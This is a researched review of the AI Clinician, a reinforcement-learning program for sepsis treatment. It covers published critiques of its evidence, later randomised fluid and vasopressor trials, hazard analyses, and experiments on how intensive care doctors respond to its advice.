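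Komorowski and colleagues called the example "cherry-picked" and correctly said that it came from a different model. They defended the reward by citing trials that had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis. They also found the patient's real treatment odd, because the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They suggested that "external factors" probably explained this. That is a reasonable guess, but it also describes confounding. If doctors had unrecorded reasons for this patient's doses, they had such reasons for other patients too.

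A second objection concerned the hospitals that the team excluded from the eRI. Jeter and colleagues calculated that only 2.3 per cent of the database's patients reached the final analysis, and they doubted the quality of the remaining data. The team required six records a day, but all six could fall within one four-hour step, leaving the other 20 hours blank. MIMIC-III, by comparison, averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1 vasopressor records a day. Jeter and colleagues also calculated that 83.5 per cent of eRI patients would have had sepsis, which they called absurd.

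The reply was right about the last figure. Jeter's group had left out some 900,000 patients who had no antibiotics or no samples sent for testing, and including them lowers the rate to 10.4 per cent. The team said they had set the exclusion rule in advance, but they did not address the possibility that records cluster in time. Such clustering matters for the dose-gap curves because a period without records can look like a period without treatment. A patient on an unrecorded infusion would then appear to have received less than advised, or to have matched advice to give nothing.

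Jeter and colleagues also noticed that the fluid curves differed between the two databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than advised, but in the eRI, receiving up to 1.2 litres less than advised appeared to make no difference. The vasopressor curves also differed substantially.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that a model normally does better on data from the hospital where it was trained, and that the MIMIC-III curve is noisier because it covers only 3,417 patients. They added that nobody knows whether restricting fluid harms patients with sepsis, and cited the 2016 CLASSIC pilot trial, whose results tended to favour restriction.

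This reply does not explain why the left side of the eRI curve is flat, because the noise is in the small MIMIC-III sample and the eRI has more than 20 times as many patients. If patients who got much less fluid than advised did no worse, the eRI curve is no evidence that the advised amount was better than a smaller one. The 2018 article had reported that mortality rose on both sides of the advised dose for both treatments.

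The last objection was that the program might give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which Jeter and colleagues said every doctor would regard as harmful. They said it could learn to do this from averaged readings. If a patient's pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, the average for that step may look normal. The program would then learn from a record of a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and survived. They also argued that about two-thirds of patients in both databases never received a vasopressor and so did not need the program's help.

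Komorowski and colleagues objected that the second point treats doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when the project was meant to find out whether those decisions could be improved. They cited a randomised trial, CENSER, in which early norepinephrine controlled shock more often. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* describes the dose as a fixed 0.05 µg/kg/min for 24 hours, which is within the AI Clinician's lowest vasopressor level, and reports fewer heart rhythm problems and less fluid on the lungs, with a trend towards fewer deaths. But CENSER tested early treatment of septic shock, so it provides little evidence about patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues granted in their reply that, for those patients, the first model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions".

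### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial avoids confounding by severity because it assigns treatments at random. No trial had tested the AI policy when the 2018 article appeared, but several have since tested its general approach of giving less fluid and more vasopressor. CLOVERS, an American trial, compared restrictive and liberal fluid treatment in 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. The full CLASSIC trial, which followed the pilot cited in the reply, compared restricted fluid with usual care in intensive care patients with septic shock. *Fluids in sepsis* reviews both. ARISE FLUIDS is the trial by Peake and colleagues.

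| Trial | Difference in fluid | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVERS | 2.1 litres less in 24 hours | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| CLASSIC | about 2 litres less | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1.1 litres less in 24 hours | 16.4% | 14.4% |

(Deaths are within 90 days. CLOVERS counted only those before the patient went home.)

Chance could easily have produced each of these differences. CLOVERS stopped after enrolling about two-thirds of its planned patients because a benefit had become unlikely. The CLASSIC pilot had favourable signs, but there were not fewer deaths in the full trial.

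ARISE FLUIDS comes closest to what the AI policy advised on average, because it changed both fluids and vasopressors early. In the group given less fluid, 86.5 per cent of patients received a vasopressor within 24 hours, against 67.6 per cent in the other group, and they started it after a median of 0.4 hours instead of 1.4. The relative risk of death by day 90 was 1.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.54, which is compatible with either a modest benefit or considerable harm.

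Another trial, EVIS, is under way in Britain. It compares usual care with early norepinephrine, given through a vein in the arm or hand and adjusted to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above. *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, a DataLookout page that tracks the trial's registry entry, lists it as still recruiting, with data collection for the main outcome due to finish in November 2026. The investigators have replaced 30-day mortality as the main outcome with days alive and out of hospital, according to a list of protocol changes from EVIS. They have also cut the target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000, and a trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect on deaths.

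These results do not refute the AI Clinician, because each trial tested a general strategy, while the program advises on individual patients. If less fluid lowered mortality from 20 to 12 per cent in half of all patients and raised it from 12 to 20 per cent in the other half, a trial comparing less fluid with the usual amount would find 16 per cent mortality in both groups. A program that could tell the two kinds of patient apart would lower mortality to 12 per cent by recommending less fluid only for those it helped.

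There is some evidence that the effect of fluid differs between patients. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* reanalysed data from the 196 CLOVERS patients with that condition. Of those assigned to less fluid, 21.7 per cent died, against 39.4 per cent of those assigned to more. If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, mortality among the other patients was roughly 13 per cent with less fluid and 11 per cent with more. But the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial had ended, and such findings often fail to replicate. In ARISE FLUIDS, the effect did not differ meaningfully by age, sex, lactate, severity, source of infection or earlier fluid, although the investigators did not report a kidney subgroup.

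Less fluid and earlier vasopressors did not reduce deaths when whole groups received them, so if the AI policy would save lives, the benefit probably has to come from choosing the right patients for each dose. The policy would also have given small vasopressor doses to patients who were not in shock. The trials did not test this even as a general strategy, because CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS enrolled patients with low blood pressure and CLASSIC enrolled patients already in septic shock.

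Researchers can test individual treatment rules in randomised trials. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it. The doctors started vasopressors early when blood pressure suggested relaxed vessels, with a diastolic pressure (the lower reading) below 50 mmHg and at least 40 mmHg below the upper reading. Patients treated by these rules received less fluid and needed organ support for a shorter time.

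## How was the paper received, and has the system been tested with doctors and patients?

When the paper came out in October 2018, Wighton wrote in Imperial College London's announcement that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors" and had matched or beaten their decisions 98 per cent of the time. The main text of the paper gives no such figure. Hospital records show how each patient fared on the dose the doctor gave, but not how they would have fared on the AI's choice, so the figure could not be calculated from them. Lord O'Shaughnessy, then a health minister, welcomed AI as a way of spotting sepsis early, which the AI Clinician does not do.

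Faisal stressed that the program made treatment decisions, while most medical AI at the time only diagnosed. "We're making it act like a doctor," he told IEEE Spectrum for its article *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*. The article raised the possibility that an AI might one day control the pumps that deliver fluids and drugs, and Faisal described such a system as "relentlessly watching over you". The reporter added that there would certainly be a "human in the loop". Gordon said that the AI would not replace doctors at the bedside, but that he would welcome its advice when he was uncertain.

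Faisal also said in the announcement that the team was "seeking to commercialise", because a technology can help patients only once it is a product that doctors and hospitals can prescribe.

Five months later, in their reply to Jeter's group, Komorowski and colleagues expressed surprise that their critics had confused a proof of concept with a finished product. They had been consistent about the system's readiness. They had asked for clinical trials in the 2018 paper, and the press coverage mentioned that the system was not ready for patients. But the publicity was wrong about how much the evidence had already shown.

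### The experience of eight doctors

Faisal said in the announcement that an intensive care doctor sees roughly 15,000 patients in a career, whereas the system had seen nearly 100,000 and so had "the life time experience of 8 doctors". Gordon said that it had learned from 100,000 patients and remembered them all equally. The MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences repeated the figure in *AI doctor insight could improve sepsis treatment*.

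The arithmetic is slightly off, because 100,000 patients would be the experience of fewer than seven such doctors. The larger problem is that the treatment rule came from only 13,666 admissions, which by Faisal's measure is a little less than one doctor's career.

All 13,666 admissions involved sepsis, while a doctor's 15,000 patients include people with head injuries, heart attacks and other conditions, so the program probably learned from more sepsis cases than one doctor would see. But a doctor also examines those patients, while the program had only 48 variables for each.

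### A reference point for other researchers

In 2018, *Nature Medicine* published a two-page commentary by the computer scientist Suchi Saria, *Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning*. Its summary describes the goal as finding individualised strategies for correcting low blood pressure in sepsis. The AI Clinician's scope was wider, since it also recommended treatment for patients with normal blood pressure and its reward depended only on survival.

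Other researchers quickly began building on the work. By March 2019, according to Komorowski and colleagues, well over a dozen preprints had used their sepsis dataset. In *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm for sepsis*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the overall system but replaced its core algorithm with one designed to choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a fixed list. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* also builds on the AI Clinician. Outside computer science, *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses it as an example to discuss who is accountable when such a system causes harm.

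The open code and free Boston database help explain this influence, because anyone could rebuild the model and try to improve it. Frequent citation has also made the original result sound firmer than it is. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Faisal, Gordon and Komorowski, states that past studies had demonstrated that the program outperforms human clinicians on average, but cites only the 2018 paper for this claim.

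### Counting hazardous decisions

The team next checked whether the program gave obviously dangerous advice. For *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with safety engineers at the University of York. They defined four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, based on expert opinion and earlier research, and counted how often doctors had encountered each in the MIMIC-III data.

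| Hazard | Time points at risk | Doctors' hazardous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload, maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

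Across all 984,269 time points, Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous choices by doctors and 20,079 by the original AI Clinician, nearly 7 per cent fewer. The doctors' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than 21,489, so either some choices met two definitions or one of the figures is a misprint. The difference between the doctors and the AI Clinician was statistically significant for three hazards but not for withholding fluid from patients with low pressure in the central veins. The significance test treated every time point as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstated the certainty.

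They then retrained the program with a different learning method and a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. The new version made 18,929 such choices, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors. This is a modest gain, given that the program was tested on the same four mistakes it had been penalised for, using the data it had trained on. One possible reason is that this kind of policy gives the same advice to everyone in a state, even though patients in the same state can have different blood pressures.

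Some choices on the list were also probably not mistakes. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. The exclusions probably also missed some patients near the end of life, and certain brain haemorrhages require deliberately high blood pressure. A program that makes fewer "hazardous" choices may therefore be departing from some sound decisions by doctors.

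The estimated values are harder to accept. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90, and the doctors 0. If survival still counted as +100 and death as −100, as in 2018, the doctors' score would mean that about half their patients died, when fewer than one in five did. An evaluation this far from the known death rate cannot show that retraining preserved the program's performance.

### What doctors did with the advice

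An advisory program can help patients only if doctors act on its recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues tested whether they do in a computer-based study with 86 intensive care doctors and 24 patient cases from MIMIC-III. For each case, a doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The screen showed the patient's data, either alone or with what doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's real recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient most closely resembled the average patient in the assigned state.

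| Extra information | Average difference in fluid (mL/hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without extra information. The differences for the AI were statistically significant, but those for other doctors' doses were not. A change of 90 mL an hour is considerable, since it adds up to 360 mL over four hours. However, the measure ignores direction and there was no right answer to compare the prescriptions with, so it shows how much they changed but not whether they improved.

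The explanations had no measurable additional effect. Doctors who rated them as useful did not follow the advice more closely, and several commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. This is understandable, because resemblance to an average patient explains how the program classified someone but gives no medical reason for a dose. When doctors were asked afterwards how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, those in training averaged 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors averaged 2.16.

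The team had hoped in 2019 that the AI Clinician would reduce the huge variation in practice between doctors. In this experiment, its advice made their prescriptions more alike only when the recommended dose was lower than they would otherwise have given. When the recommended dose was higher, their prescriptions varied more.

Micocci and colleagues describe the disagreements in more detail. They interviewed a small group of intensive care doctors and nurses and took some of them through a real case, a 45-year-old woman on a ventilator. Ten hours into treatment, her mean arterial pressure was 96 mmHg and she was passing very little urine. The AI Clinician recommended twice as much fluid as she had received (273 against 137) and a quarter of the vasopressor (0.05 against 0.20), although it usually tends towards less fluid and more vasopressor.

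One nurse worried that extra fluid would overload the patient. Another could not see why the program recommended continuing any vasopressor once the blood pressure target had been reached. A junior doctor on a night shift would follow the program only if its advice seemed sensible and agreed with his or her own view, so it would change treatment very little. The doctor would still prefer a colleague's opinion.

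### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The opposite danger is that doctors will accept bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses for six patients, before and after receiving a recommendation for each. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The researchers invented all the recommendations rather than taking them from the AI Clinician, but told the physicians that the tool had done well on past data.

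The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected the advice.

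The physicians let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or about 6 if every request for help would have prevented the error. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and nobody was short of time. Subtler mistakes in a busy unit would presumably be harder to catch. In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommended dose. This persuaded two junior doctors to let an unsafe dose through.

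Explanations seem to have been little help here either. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 of the physicians, who had worn eye-tracking glasses. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704). They did not clearly look at the explanations more often, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

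Festor and colleagues recognise a dilemma in relying on doctors as a safeguard. To improve on ordinary care, a system must sometimes recommend unusual doses, and a doctor may be unable to tell which of these would help and which would harm. Physicians stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, which suggests that this caution has a drawback, but the advice was invented, so the experiment cannot show how it would affect real patients.

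### XP1 and XP2

Two British studies were meant to run the program in hospitals. In 2018 the researchers told IEEE Spectrum that they would first run it without showing doctors its advice, then see whether patients did better when their doctors happened to choose the same treatment. That would have repeated the matched-dose comparison on new patients, with the same confounding by severity of illness.

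The study that followed had a more limited aim. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a research ethics committee approved it in January 2022. The system was to process patient records from two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", meaning the doctors on duty would not see its recommendations, and researchers would compare those recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The target was 15 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*.

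In the same entry, the team estimates that the program could lower mortality by 10 per cent in relative terms, but does not explain the calculation. The policy values in the 2018 paper roughly imply a far larger fall, from 17 per cent mortality to about 1 per cent.

XP2 was to run the program in real time on bedside computers in three intensive care units at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, including both patients and doctors. The outcomes in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* include how often the system failed or froze, how long it took to respond, whether doctors thought its doses appropriate, and whether they would change a prescription because of it, but not whether patients survived. The investigators described XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial that would test whether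 the system improved patients' outcomes.

Neither study appears to have published results. The XP2 entry describes XP1 in the past tense, with off-duty doctors reviewing batches of patient data, so at least part of XP1 seems to have taken place. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the XP1 registry entry lists the study as enrolling, while DecenTrialz's copy lists its status as unknown. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, but a copy of its entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, shows no update since that February. In November 2023 Nagendran and colleagues still referred to an "ongoing prospective evaluation" of the AI Clinician. It is unclear whether XP2 ever enrolled anyone.

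Software that detects sepsis has been used much more extensively in hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an evaluation of one warning system, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. That comparison was not randomised, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the AI Clinician's curves, but clinicians were using the system.

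### Reinforcement learning for sepsis since 2018

Later researchers have applied the approach to other drugs, often with the same kind of evidence. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that mortality in intensive care was lowest among patients whose steroid treatment matched the program's advice, and that the program's policy scored higher than the clinicians' in off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's two main results were of the same kind, and severity of illness could distort both sets of results in the same way.

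*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, the OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), applied reinforcement learning to the narrower question of when patients already on norepinephrine should start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Under the resulting rule, 87 per cent of patients in the external test data would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were about a fifth lower after adjustment for differences between patients. This improves on the AI Clinician's unadjusted curves, but the adjustment cannot correct for anything the records omit.

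Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have designed a study to test whether clinicians find AI advice acceptable before anyone uses it on patients. Under their protocol, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, clinicians try to distinguish AI-generated treatment recommendations from human ones and judge whether they are safe and appropriate. Advice could pass this test by closely imitating ordinary practice, so the results will be weak evidence of whether it improves on that practice.
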